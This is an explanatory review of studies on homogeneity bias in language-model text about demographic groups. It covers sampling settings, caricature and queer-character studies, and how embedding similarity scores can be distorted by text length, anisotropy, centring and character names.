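Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Probability of differentiation, a measure from psychology, is the chance that two random members of a group differ in some attribute. Here it is the chance that two draws from the same list give different tokens.

Suppose a model has written "After work she went to the", and only four words can follow:

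| Next word | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| garden | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| library | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| harbour | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| **Entropy** | **1.36** | **2.00** |
| **Probability of differentiation** | **0.48** | **0.75** |

If homogeneity bias arose this way, texts about Black people and women should look more like the column for group A. But Lee and Jeon found that both measures barely differed between the groups.

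This makes it unlikely that the models choose from a narrower range of words at each step. The entropy of a whole text is the sum of the average entropies of its steps. If texts about two groups are equally long and have the same average entropy at each step, the model has roughly as many ways of writing about one group as about the other. One group's texts can then be more alike only if the possible texts are more similar to each other, rather than fewer in number.

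An even choice between "brave" and "courageous" has an entropy of 1 and a probability of differentiation of 0.5. So does an even choice between "baker" and "astronaut", which would lead to two very different stories. Averaging could also hide an important difference. In a text of 100 tokens, a single token might determine the hero's job, but the other 99 would dominate the average.

Lee and Jeon's suggested explanation is that texts about some groups share a style, even though the choice of words at each step is no narrower. This would be homogeneity bias in how the texts are written, much as the 2024 paper claimed. But their measurements don't test this explanation, and a narrower range of jobs or plots, or an artefact of the encoder, would fit the measurements equally well.

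### Changing how randomly the model writes

If a model's texts about some groups are too uniform, an obvious remedy is to make it write more randomly. Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small model that can also read images. Each prompt contained a computer-generated face and asked for a 50-word story about the person. The 60 faces came in pairs that shared features and differed mainly in whether people saw them as Black or White. The model wrote 3,000 stories at each randomness setting, 50 for each face.

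Lee varied two settings, temperature and top p. Temperature *T* changes each probability *p* to *p*^(1/*T*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would reduce group A's "kitchen" from 0.70 to 0.47, while a temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 0.94. Top p keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes to reach a chosen total probability. With top p at 0.6, "kitchen" would be the only word left for group A.

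| Setting | Black compared with White | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 1 (default) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 2 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Top p 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Top p 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Top p 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Top p 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Top p 1 (default) | 0.16 | 0.43 |

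*Gaps in standard deviations. A positive gap means that stories about Black people, or about women, were more alike.*

The expected gap appeared in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was race at temperature 2, where the output may have been barely readable. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) reports that GPT-4 wrote gibberish at a temperature of only 1.4. GPT-4o mini's stories became less alike as the temperature rose to 1.5, then more alike at 2, possibly because the encoder represents all gibberish similarly.

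Raising the temperature to as high as 1.5 nearly eliminated the race gap but widened the gender gap, so temperature is not a general remedy. The race gap also shrank when Lee lowered top p, even though that makes the writing less random and a higher temperature makes it more random. It is hard to think of one mechanism that would explain both reductions.

Some of the variation between settings may be noise. Lee changed one setting at a time, so temperature 1 and top p 1 should be the same default condition, run twice, but the race gap was 0.25 in one run and 0.16 in the other. If the published standard errors of about 0.002 were right, chance would almost never produce a difference that large. They are probably too small because, as in the 2024 experiment, they come from a statistical model that treats overlapping pairs of stories as separate evidence. OpenAI may also have changed the language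 model between runs. Differences of 0.1 between neighbouring settings are therefore weak evidence that the setting matters. The gender gap was 0.43 both times, so it looks much steadier.

Randomness also does little to reduce general homogenisation. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports tests of 20 combinations of temperature and top p on several versions of OLMo, an open model. Top p had no consistent effect on how alike a version's stories were. Temperature appreciably affected only one version, which had been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Its self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1. In the 2024 comparison with human participants, GPT-4 used as many different phrases as people did only once its output had become incoherent, and it was still less diverse than they were on three other measures.

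### One-word answers

In their *Probability of Differentiation* paper, Lee and Lai (2024) used a measure that does not require sentence embeddings. They asked GPT-4 to complete a description of a person's situation with a single word or expression, using 18 cues, and calculated the probability of differentiation over each group's answers. For example, if 60% of the answers were "office" and 40% were "home", it would be 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48.

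Across five studies, homogeneity bias varied greatly with the cue, and even small, arbitrary changes to the wording of the prompt could alter it significantly. Lee and Lai concluded that the bias is brittle and that earlier results may have reflected biases in the encoders.

This method detects only content, since a one-word answer has no narration, so its results can't count against a claim about manner. It may also miss some narrowness in content. Suppose half of a group's characters are nurses and half are engineers, and half live in villages and half in cities. Each attribute on its own has a probability of differentiation of 0.5. But if every nurse lives in a village and every engineer in a city, the model is writing only two kinds of character, whereas free mixing would give four. A measure that takes one attribute at a time would treat both cases as equally varied, though the stories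 in the first would be more repetitive.

Still, this brittleness is a problem for the original claim, because a general tendency to portray some groups as all alike should show up under most reasonable prompts.

### Caricature and queer characters

Two other studies examine narrowness by testing whether a person's identity dominates the text. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) studied caricature in GPT-4's imitations of people. They had it write online forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of person, including a Black person, a conservative, an 80-year-old and, as a default, "a person". GPT-4 wrote 100 responses for each combination of person and topic.

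Cheng and colleagues define a caricature as something that is both recognisable and exaggerated. To test recognisability, they trained a classifier on sentence embeddings to distinguish each group's responses from the default person's. It did better than chance for every group, and in the interviews it was right more than 95% of the time.

To measure exaggeration, they also had GPT-4 write comments by each kind of person with no topic given. They picked out the words that distinguished these from the default person's comments on the topic, and used the words' embeddings to define a direction running from topic to identity. Each set of comments then gets an average cosine similarity *s* to that direction, and

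exaggeration = (*s* − *s*_default) / (*s*_identity − *s*_default)

Here *s*_default is the *s* of the default person's comments on the topic, and *s*_identity is the *s* of the group's comments with no topic. If *s*_default were 0.1 and *s*_identity were 0.5, comments with an *s* of 0.3 would score 0.5, halfway between a normal comment on the topic and a comment only about the writer's identity.

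In the forum setting, caricature scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative writers. They were lowest for men and women, and unexpectedly low for Asian writers. On the topic of computers and electronics, a nonbinary writer's comments were about identity, while the default person's were about computers. General topics produced more caricature than specific ones. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this by giving GPT-4 health topics at five levels of detail, and caricature declined as detail increased.

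The exaggeration score can pick up both content and manner because it uses embeddings, but the printed examples differ mostly in content. The score also measures an average difference, so a hundred comments about a hundred different identity issues would score high on caricature and still be quite varied. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. For example, when no topic was given, the woman simulated by GPT-4 praised a new vacuum cleaner.

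*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) looks at queer characters. Its revised version covers four open models, including Qwen3.5, released in 2026. The models wrote role-played replies and letters of 150 to 250 words in everyday settings, such as talking to a landlord, a doctor or a friend. The study compares queer identities ("gay man", "trans woman") with unmarked ones ("man", "woman", "person") and with marked non-queer ones ("cis man", "straight woman"). In one example, when a friend asks about holiday plans, the cis man talks about his ageing parents, while the gay man complains that his aunt called his boyfriend just a friend.

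After removing the identity terms, the researchers trained a classifier to predict each text's category from word counts. For Gemma 3 in the conversations between friends, it correctly identified 94% of the queer texts, 83% of the marked non-queer texts and 76% of the unmarked ones. The queer texts were the easiest to identify in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting. However, 20 of the 32 identity phrases were queer and only three were unmarked. A classifier that favoured the most common category in unclear cases would produce the same pattern, so the size of these differences is hard to interpret.

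Ghosal and colleagues showed LGBTQ+ annotators 204 texts each from Gemma and Llama, without the identity terms. From the ratings, they estimated that 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of Llama's contained signs of the identity, and that annotators recognised nearly all of these texts. They found no comparably reliable signal in the non-queer texts.

The researchers also introduced a measure called topic divergence. They used a topic model to find the share of texts on each topic for two groups, giving distributions *P* and *Q*. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from their average, *M*:

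divergence = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 when the groups have the same topics in the same proportions and 1 when they share none. Suppose 50% of the replies by gay men are about family conflict and 50% are about holiday plans, compared with 10% and 90% for men in general. The divergence is then about 0.15.

Queer texts differed significantly in topic from both other categories in every setting. They focused on pronouns and discrimination. In the doctor's office, they also focused on hormones and transition, while other patients had a wider range of complaints. The categories shared many more topics in recommendation letters.

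Topic divergence is designed to detect differences in content. The word-count classifier and the annotators could also respond to how the stories were told, but the words most strongly tied to queer texts included "pronouns", "hormone" and "inclusive", which again suggests a difference in content. Divergence also doesn't show which group is narrower. If one group's texts were 90% about work and 10% about family, and the other's were the reverse, the divergence would be large even though both groups were equally uniform. The examples in *Unequal Voices* make it plausible that queer characters have a narrower range of concerns, but the main figure shows only that their concerns are different.

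### Possible causes

Homogeneity bias has at least three plausible causes, and the evidence on each is indirect. One is uneven training text. Lee and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models write more varied texts about groups that their training text covers more. Lee and Jeon's result is compatible with this, because a difference in what models have learned about groups does not have to show up as a difference in uncertainty about the next token.

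But quantity of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Women surely appear in web text far more often than Black Americans do, so if quantity explained everything, the gender gap should be smaller than the racial gap. It was smaller in the 2024 experiment, but it was larger at all ten settings in the study using faces.

Stereotyped associations are another possible explanation. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on diversity in model output, distinguishes stereotyping, which ties a group to a few fixed roles, from erasure, in which a model leaves a group out unless a prompt mentions it. The two could reinforce each other. If queer characters seldom appear in stories where nobody asked for them, a model may have learned to treat queerness as the point of any text that mentions it. The caricature results fit this account fairly well, because a specific topic gives the model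 something else to write about. But the account doesn't fully explain why the 2024 gap persisted even when every story was about a chef cooking for a loved one.

Some of the difference could also be realistic. Ghosal and colleagues accept that a model might reasonably write more about workplace discrimination when the worker is queer, if queer people do face more of it, so they chose neutral settings. But neutral settings don't entirely remove the problem, because real conversations about family or work may also differ between groups.

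The remaining possible cause is the label itself. Naming an identity that usually goes unnamed, such as "White American" or "cis", may change what the model writes. Ghosal and colleagues' three categories allow a partial test. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and setting, the classifier recognised marked non-queer texts more often than unmarked ones. Naming such an identity therefore seems to change the text, although there were also three times as many marked phrases, which would help the classifier. Naming can't be the only cause, because queer texts differed in topic even from marked non-queer texts.

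Even an unlabelled default such as "person" is not neutral. Cheng and colleagues point out that English speakers often take the word to mean a man, and that language models do something similar. This may partly explain why men scored so low on caricature.

Using faces avoids the naming problem for race, because the prompt does not mention race. The race gap persisted, so the phrase "White American" did not create it. Lee and colleagues had argued that the phrase probably made the 2024 gap look too small. If so, removing the label should have widened the gap. With the same encoder, the gap between Black and White Americans instead fell from 0.49 in the 2024 experiment to 0.25 and 0.16 in the two default runs with faces. The model and text length also changed, so this is only weak evidence against their argument.

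A cleaner test of what causes homogeneity bias would require training models on deliberately different data, as Lee and colleagues proposed. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

### Longer stories and newer models

Fifty-word stories and forum comments leave little room for narration. *Biased Tales* is still the closest test of variety in full-length stories. Its bedtime stories varied about equally for every kind of family, except when the prompt gave a nationality.

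Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, looked more closely at nationality. They asked five models for stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. They wanted to know whether the models wrote different stories for different countries or just put local names and objects into a common template. For example, a template might have a boy return his extra change after buying a samosa in Bangalore or a sandwich in Chicago.

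For each nationality, the researchers ranked words by how strongly they were associated with it, then deleted the highest-ranked words until a classifier could no longer tell which country a story was for. They had to delete only 9% to 17% of the vocabulary. The remaining text shared more multi-word sequences across nationalities than the original stories did, which suggests a common template.

This is evidence of general homogenisation. It also suggests that models don't narrate very differently for each country, since much of the exact wording is the same. But the method removes any word tied to a nationality, whether "samosa" or an adverb that sets the tone, so it could remove some differences in how the stories are told along with references to local objects. And because it compares stories across countries, it doesn't show whether the stories for one country are more alike than those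 for another.

The models in this study were also fairly old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) likewise found gender bias in an open-ended story task with an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen3.5 is the only 2026 model in any of these experiments, and it wrote role-play and letters. There appears to be no published test of racial or gender homogeneity in longer stories by the leading models of 2026.

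## What text-similarity scores can and cannot show

Most of the evidence for homogeneity bias comes from one measure, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a group's texts. Two stories can score high because they share a subject, phrases or a hero's name, because their sentences have similar structures, or because both are long. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a higher score for one group cannot by itself show a bias in how the stories are told.

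### What the average adds up

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, write the average in a form that makes the problem easier to see. Scale each of a group's *n* embeddings to length 1 and add them up to get a vector *s*. The average cosine similarity over all pairs is then

*H* = (*s* · *s* − *n*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

This gives the same result as going through the pairs one by one. In the firefighter example, the scaled embeddings are (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which add up to (2.4, 1.4). So *s* · *s* is 7.72, and *H* is (7.72 − 3)/6, or about 0.79, as before.

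Dividing *s* by *n* gives the group's mean vector. For a large group, *H* is nearly equal to the squared length of that vector (with 500 texts, the two differ by at most about 0.002). If the embeddings point in many different directions, they largely cancel out and the mean vector is short. Any component they all share remains in the mean and raises *H*, whatever that component represents.

Squared lengths along directions at right angles simply add up. Suppose that one direction in an embedding recorded only a story's subject and another only its phrasing:

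| Contribution to *H* | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared subject | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Shared phrasing | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

An auditor who saw only the totals would find no bias, even though the phrasing is much more uniform in group B. Real embeddings are harder to interpret because they have hundreds of unlabeled directions, and one direction may reflect several features of a text.

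One direction can account for nearly the whole similarity score. Liu and Shu compared three encoders on Reddit comments. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT, while BGE and mpnet are trained to compare sentences. A single direction accounted for 99.9% of the average score under DeBERTa, 99.4% under BGE and 94.4% under mpnet. Many encoders place all texts in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts get high scores. Random pairs of comments averaged 0.924 under DeBERTa, 0.520 under BGE and 0.111 under mpnet.

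A high baseline raises every group's score, so it doesn't create a gap between groups. But it lets a small shift along the dominant direction outweigh everything else in the embedding. It also means that raw scores from different encoders can't be compared. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) reports that encoders differed greatly in how tightly they packed texts of identical length but did about equally well on practical tasks.

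### Longer texts look more alike

Liu and Shu rechecked an earlier study by Liu of two political forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. That study used DeBERTa and found that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT appeared, relative to their earlier trend, while liberals' comments changed much less. The reported rise in similarity was 0.0081.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. Under DeBERTa, *H* rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. This increase of 0.064 is about eight times the rise that the earlier study attributed to conservatives' writing. Under BGE, *H* rose from 0.452 to 0.612, so training an encoder to compare sentences doesn't guarantee that its scores will be unaffected by length. Only mpnet was nearly unaffected, staying between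 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

Cutting a comment to ten words also removes most of its content, so this test does not perfectly isolate the effect of length. However, *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) describes the opposite test, in which researchers lengthened documents in a way meant to preserve their meaning, and the embeddings still changed. One likely reason is pooling, the step in which an encoder merges the vectors for a text's words into one. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* argues mathematically that pooling itself makes embeddings more similar.

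Comment length could explain the Reddit result. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about the same length. The similarity score fell while the comments were shrinking and levelled off when they stopped, and this levelling off looked like a rise compared with the earlier downward trend.

Liu and Shu tested this explanation with a placebo. They replaced every comment with a random comment of roughly the same length, drawn from all groups and all months, and repeated the analysis fifty times. This preserved each group's mix of lengths but removed its topics, authors and politics, so any consistent pattern that remained had to come from length. In their reanalysis, the extra rise among conservatives was 0.0089 with the real comments and 0.0072 with the placebo, so length alone reproduced 81% of it. When they compared comments only within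 five bands of length and averaged the results, the difference between conservatives and liberals was no longer statistically significant under any of the three encoders.

After ChatGPT's release, answers on the technical site Unix & Linux grew from 95 to 110 words on average. Their similarity under DeBERTa jumped, but the placebo jumped even more. The measure had therefore given a false sign of homogenisation on two platforms: one where texts had stopped shrinking, and Unix & Linux, where they had grown.

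An audit of demographic bias usually compares groups at a single point in time, so trends over time are less of a problem. But if a model tends to write longer stories about one group, an encoder like DeBERTa could give that group's stories higher similarity scores even if they were no more uniform in any other respect.

### How a correction can reverse a real effect

A common remedy for anisotropy is to subtract the average embedding from each embedding (centring), then scale the results back to length 1 (renormalising). This removes the component that all the texts share, but Liu and Shu found that it can also reverse a real effect.

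Centring and renormalising text embeddings can reverse a similarity result. Liu and Shu showed this using 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which some people wrote unaided and others could first see ideas from a language model. Stories by people who had seen one AI idea were more alike than the unaided ones. Liu and Shu reproduced this result with uncentred embeddings from all three encoders, with gaps of 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. After centring and renormalising, the same stories appeared less alike than the unaided ones, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

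This happens because renormalising discards each text's distance from the average and keeps only its direction. Suppose some people are standing in a town square and others are scattered over hills to the north and south, so that everyone's average position is in the square. From that point, the people in the square lie in every direction, while those on the northern hill all lie roughly to the north. Anyone who looked only at direction would conclude that the people on the northern hill were closer together than those in the square. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so renormalising turned small differences between them into large differences in direction.

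The same could happen in an audit of demographic groups. Three of the four racial groups in the 2024 ChatGPT experiment were minorities, and hardship was a common theme in the texts about all three. The average embedding would therefore probably be closer to the texts about minorities, so centring and renormalising the embeddings could hide or even reverse the gap. Lee and colleagues subtracted the average from the similarity scores rather than from the embeddings, which changes the units but not which group scores higher.

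Liu and Shu recommend measures that do not renormalise. For Doshi and Hauser's stories, they calculated the squared distance from each story to the average of the other stories written under the same condition. Centring does not change these distances, and the original effect appeared again, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

### Does length explain the 2024 result?

Liu and Shu also surveyed 31 studies that measure homogenisation or diversity with embeddings, and rated how exposed each was to these problems. They rated Lee and colleagues' experiment medium or higher, chiefly because it used BERT. The rating means that the conditions for an artefact are present, but it doesn't refute the result. Liu and Shu say that only a study's own data can show whether its result holds. The ratings are their own judgments, based on the methods each paper describes.

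The experiment's details suggest that length is not the main cause of the racial gaps. The texts averaged 26.61 words, with a standard deviation of only 2.70. Texts about White Americans made up a quarter of the total. With so little variation, their average length could differ from that of the other texts by at most about six words, and only if lengths did not vary within either group.

In the truncation test, the DeBERTa score rose by about 0.016 on average for each doubling of length. A six-word difference is about a third of a doubling for these texts, so it would raise the score by roughly 0.006. The gap between African and White Americans was 0.33 standard deviations, or about 0.01 in raw similarity if the ten pairs of stories printed in the supplement are typical. Length would therefore account for only about 60% of the gap even in this extreme case. A one-word difference in average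 length would account for about a tenth. These figures are only a guide, because length may affect BERT scores more than DeBERTa scores, especially in short texts.

Lee and colleagues also found the racial gaps with all three sentence-trained encoders they tried, including mpnet, whose scores barely changed with length on Reddit. On Stack Exchange, mpnet scores fell as answers grew to about 40 words, while DeBERTa scores rose. If texts about minorities had merely been longer, BERT would probably have shown a positive gap and mpnet a negative one, but both showed a positive gap. Lee and Jeon also used a sentence-trained encoder and found the bias in most of their six models.

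Anyone with the original 52,000 texts could use Liu and Shu's placebo to settle whether text length explains the racial gaps. Within each of the 13 formats, they would replace every text with a random one of exactly the same number of words, drawn from all eight groups, and then recompute the gaps. Placebo gaps close to zero would rule out length as the cause, while gaps close to the published ones would mean the BERT result is an artefact of length. Recomputing the real gaps using only pairs of equally long texts would also help. Lee and colleagues published their analysis code, so this would take little new programming.

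A good result on this test would make the gap more credible, but it would not show that the gap lies in how the stories are told. The racial gaps were at least as large with the sentence-trained encoders as with BERT in nearly every case, which weakly suggests that much of the sameness is in content. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* recounts an earlier finding about contrastive training, which teaches an encoder to give related texts similar embeddings. After such training, topical words dominate a sentence's embedding, while function words such as "the" and "of" have little independent influence. The sentence-trained encoders may therefore be better at detecting shared subjects than shared sentence patterns. The comparison with BERT is only weak evidence because a standard deviation doesn't mean the same thing under different encoders.

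### Shared names can outweigh the plot

Characters' names can also distort similarity scores. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, illustrate this with three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro gently examines an injured bird and feeds it. In the second, Jelani does the same. In the third, Alejandro tracks the bird down and eats it. If the score reflected the plot, it should be higher for the first two stories than for the two about Alejandro, but the reverse was true in 13 of 14 encoders.

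| Encoder | Same plot, different names | Different plots, same name |
|---|---|---|
| gemini | 0.864 | 0.848 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 0.780 | 0.798 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.755 | 0.778 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.741 | 0.808 |
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 0.579 | 0.907 |

This example somewhat exaggerates the effect of names. Both stories about Alejandro contain the phrase "the injured bird", while the one about Jelani has a "wounded" bird and different wording nearly everywhere else. In a cleaner test, the researchers took short summaries of films and made 20 versions of each, changing only the names of people and countries. If names made no difference, the versions would have an average similarity of 1. The averages ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the encoder. When they changed only people's names in summaries of books, the averages were 0.75 to 0.91. The similarity also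 fell when all the replacement names came from one country, so the effect doesn't depend on mixing cultures.

The researchers then built ten sets of three paragraphs. Each set had an original, a paraphrase with different names, and a paragraph with the original names but a different meaning. They calculated how often a randomly chosen paraphrase pair would score higher than a randomly chosen same-name pair, which would be 50% by chance. For 13 of the 14 encoders, the figure was only 7% to 36%. After the researchers deleted the names, it was at least 94% for every encoder. Ten sets is a small sample, and the researchers designed them to expose the effect of names, but the size of the change leaves little doubt that names affect the scores.

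Manchanda and Shivaswamy did not study demographic bias in generated stories, but their results suggest how names could distort an audit. The chance that two random stories share a hero's name is the sum of the squared shares of each name. If a model uses five names equally often for one group, it is 5 × 0.2², or 20%. If it uses fifty names equally often for another group, it is 2%. Suppose that a shared name adds 0.05 to the similarity of two otherwise different stories. The first group would then score higher by

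0.05 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.009

This is close to the raw gap of about 0.01 between texts about African and White Americans in the 2024 experiment. The 0.05 is invented, and the real figure would depend on the encoder and how often the name appears. But the example shows that reusing names could create a gap between two groups whose stories are otherwise equally varied, or widen an existing one. It could also hide a gap if the model reused names more for the group whose stories are otherwise more varied.

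Names probably had little effect on the 2024 experiment, since only one of the twenty stories about White men printed in the supplement names its hero. They are more likely to affect similarity scores for longer stories, whose characters usually have names. *Biased Tales* found less variety in bedtime stories for Sri Lankan families than in those for Italian ones, and it would be worth checking whether that gap remains after the names are deleted. If a model gives nearly every girl from one country the same name, the stories do vary less in content, but this does not show that the narrator tells them in a more uniform way.

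### Shared agenda and shared voice

Similarity scores on a forum rise when many people discuss the same news, even after correction for length and anisotropy. Liu and Shu tried to separate this shared agenda from a shared voice, a tendency to discuss things in the same way. This part of their paper comes closest to separating content from manner.

Researchers used mpnet to find the direction that best captured each week's comments on each forum. They treated the strength of the comments along that direction as the agenda, then removed it and measured the remaining similarity. They also measured the similarity of comments replying to the same post, which are more likely to share a subject.

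The agenda measure alone explained 78% of the weekly variation in similarity on r/AskALiberal and 44% on r/AskConservatives. These percentages are probably high partly because the method uses whichever direction captures the most of each week's comments. In a more informative test, the researchers chose 30 American political events in advance and measured the similarity between comments under different posts. It rose in the week of an event and the week after, and was back to normal by the sixth week. The agenda measure also rose, but the remaining similarity and the similarity of replies to the same post did not. People apparently began discussing the same topic without writing more alike.

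Liu and Shu present this as a demonstration of the problem, not a solution. A single direction captures an agenda only roughly. If two big stories broke in the same week, removing the direction that mainly reflected the first could leave part of the second, which they would then count as voice. The direction could also capture some of the manner of the comments. After an attack, for instance, many comments might be both about the attack and unusually sombre, so removing the direction would also remove some of their shared tone.

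The method would raise the same difficulties with stories about demographic groups. In the 2024 experiment, the strongest direction among the texts about African Americans might well reflect hardship. Removing that direction would be a useful check, but the remaining similarity could still come from the characters' jobs, families or meals. Treating all of that similarity as voice would repeat the weak step in Lee and colleagues' argument, which attributed to manner whatever a topic model did not account for.

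It is safer to measure separately what a story says and how it is told, and to check that each measure responds to the right one. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, did this for computer code, where the distinction is easier to draw. He studied 61,565 programs that people had submitted to contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning platform. One measure compared short sequences of code to capture its literal form, and the other used embeddings designed to capture what the code was meant to do. To test the measures, he built programs that combined five ways of solving a problem with five ways of naming variables. The embeddings placed programs with the same solution closer together, while the measure of literal form grouped those with the same naming style.

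After ChatGPT appeared, the programs became more alike in form, especially in routine elements such as variable names and the code for loading data, but Burtch found no significant change in the variety of approaches. In a further analysis, programs were more alike on average in both form and approach in contests where more of the code appeared to be written with AI, though the association with approach was only about half as large. This is general homogenisation in people's work, not homogeneity bias against a group, but it shows that form and substance can change by different amounts in the same texts, which a single similarity score would not reveal.

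## Evidence from wording and tone

A researcher can score each text on one feature of its prose, such as how positive or how formal it is, instead of comparing whole texts. A gap between groups is then easier to interpret than a gap in similarity. These scores are limited as evidence of biased telling because most studies report only average differences, not differences in variety, and many of the scores depend on a story's events at least as much as on how it is told.

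### How the instruments work

Take the sentence "The frightened girl waited for her uncle." Four common instruments would each register something different in it.

The simplest way to measure tone is with a word list. One widely used list, NRC-VAD, rates about 20,000 English words from 0 to 1 for valence (negative to positive), arousal (passive to active) and dominance (weak to powerful). Suppose a story says that a frightened girl waited. With invented ratings of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 for "frightened" and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for "waited", the girl would average 0.25, 0.55 and 0.25, which would make her unhappy, fairly agitated and weak. Replacing "frightened" with "eager" would raise her valence, but it would also change her state of mind, so the score would reflect a fact about her as well as the narrator's tone.

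Verb lexicons record what a verb implies about the people involved. Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017), in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, had three crowdworkers rate how much agency each of 2,000 verbs gives its subject. For 1,700 verbs, the crowdworkers also rated whether the subject or the object had more power. The paper gives a princess who "waited for her prince" as an example of low agency, so the girl waiting for her uncle would have low agency too. A man who "implored" a tribunal has less power than the tribunal, while one who "demanded" something of it has more.

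These judgments are fairly subjective. Two raters chose the same label only 51% of the time for agency and 56% for power, although they rarely chose opposite ones. Sap and colleagues then applied the lexicon to 772 film scripts. The odds that a character was a woman were about 60% lower for each standard deviation increase in the character's use of high-agency verbs.

The raters saw only phrases with placeholders, such as "X rescued Y", which kept gender out of their judgments but also removed the context. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) describes a later lexicon whose raters saw full sentences, such as one about a firefighter rescuing a boy. Software can also attach a verb to the wrong person. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) gives an example in which gay people received a high agency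 score because "homosexual" appeared in the subject of "violate", though the word described relationships, not people. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022) reports gender bias even among verbs with high agency and power, so a heroine could score as high as a hero even if all her decisive acts were domestic.

For formality, some researchers use a classifier that has learned from examples of formal and informal sentences. Others use a formula based on parts of speech, each counted as a percentage of all words:

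formality = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

In the sample sentence, five of the seven words belong to the first four classes and two ("waited" and "her") belong to the others, which gives a score of 71. "She was afraid, so she waited for him" could describe the same event, but it scores 31. The formula is therefore more sensitive to manner than a word list. But an action story needs more verbs, which lower its formality score even if the narrator is no more casual.

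Readability formulas use only the length of words and sentences. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader would need:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The sample sentence has seven words and ten syllables, which gives a grade of 4.0. Splitting it into "The girl was afraid. She waited for her uncle." lowers the grade to 1.9 without changing what happens. This instrument depends less on the story's events than the other three do, but events can still affect it, since a story about a veterinarian is likely to have longer words than a story about a cook.

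### Heroes and heroines in GPT-3.5's stories

In *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024) applied the valence, arousal and dominance ratings to nearly half a million short stories. People wrote 272,600 of them for a Reddit forum where users turn each other's ideas into stories. GPT-3.5 wrote the other 206,226 from the same ideas, with a target of 500 words.

The researchers treated the most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist and used pronouns to sort the stories by point of view. They could compare genders only in third-person stories, because "I" doesn't indicate the narrator's gender. A program called COMeT then inferred unstated facts about the protagonist. For example, it might infer that a girl who waits at a window all night is worried. The researchers scored the words in these inferences and averaged the scores for each story.

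Many of the words were not on the rated list. To estimate a missing valence rating, the researchers averaged the embeddings of highly positive words and subtracted the average for highly negative ones. This gave a direction from negative to positive, and a word's score was its cosine similarity to that direction. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with known ratings on the three scales.

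| Scale | Human stories, male | Human stories, female | GPT-3.5, male | GPT-3.5, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.43 (0.99) | −0.38 (1.02) | 0.34 (0.70) | 0.47 (0.70) |
| Arousal | 0.30 (1.12) | 0.22 (1.12) | −0.24 (0.71) | −0.37 (0.68) |
| Dominance | −0.47 (0.93) | −0.53 (0.92) | 0.45 (0.71) | 0.37 (0.70) |
| Appearance | 0.22 (0.99) | 0.36 (1.04) | −0.33 (0.79) | −0.13 (0.82) |

*Average scores of third-person protagonists, in standard deviations from the average of all stories. The spread within each group is in brackets.*

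In both GPT-3.5's stories and the human-written ones, heroines were more positive than heroes, less active and less dominant, and their descriptions had more to do with appearance. All four gaps were larger in GPT-3.5's stories, but still small. If the positivity scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random GPT-3.5 heroine would score higher than a random GPT-3.5 hero about 55% of the time. GPT-3.5's heroes were 0.77 more positive than the human writers' heroes, about six times the gap between its own heroes and heroines.

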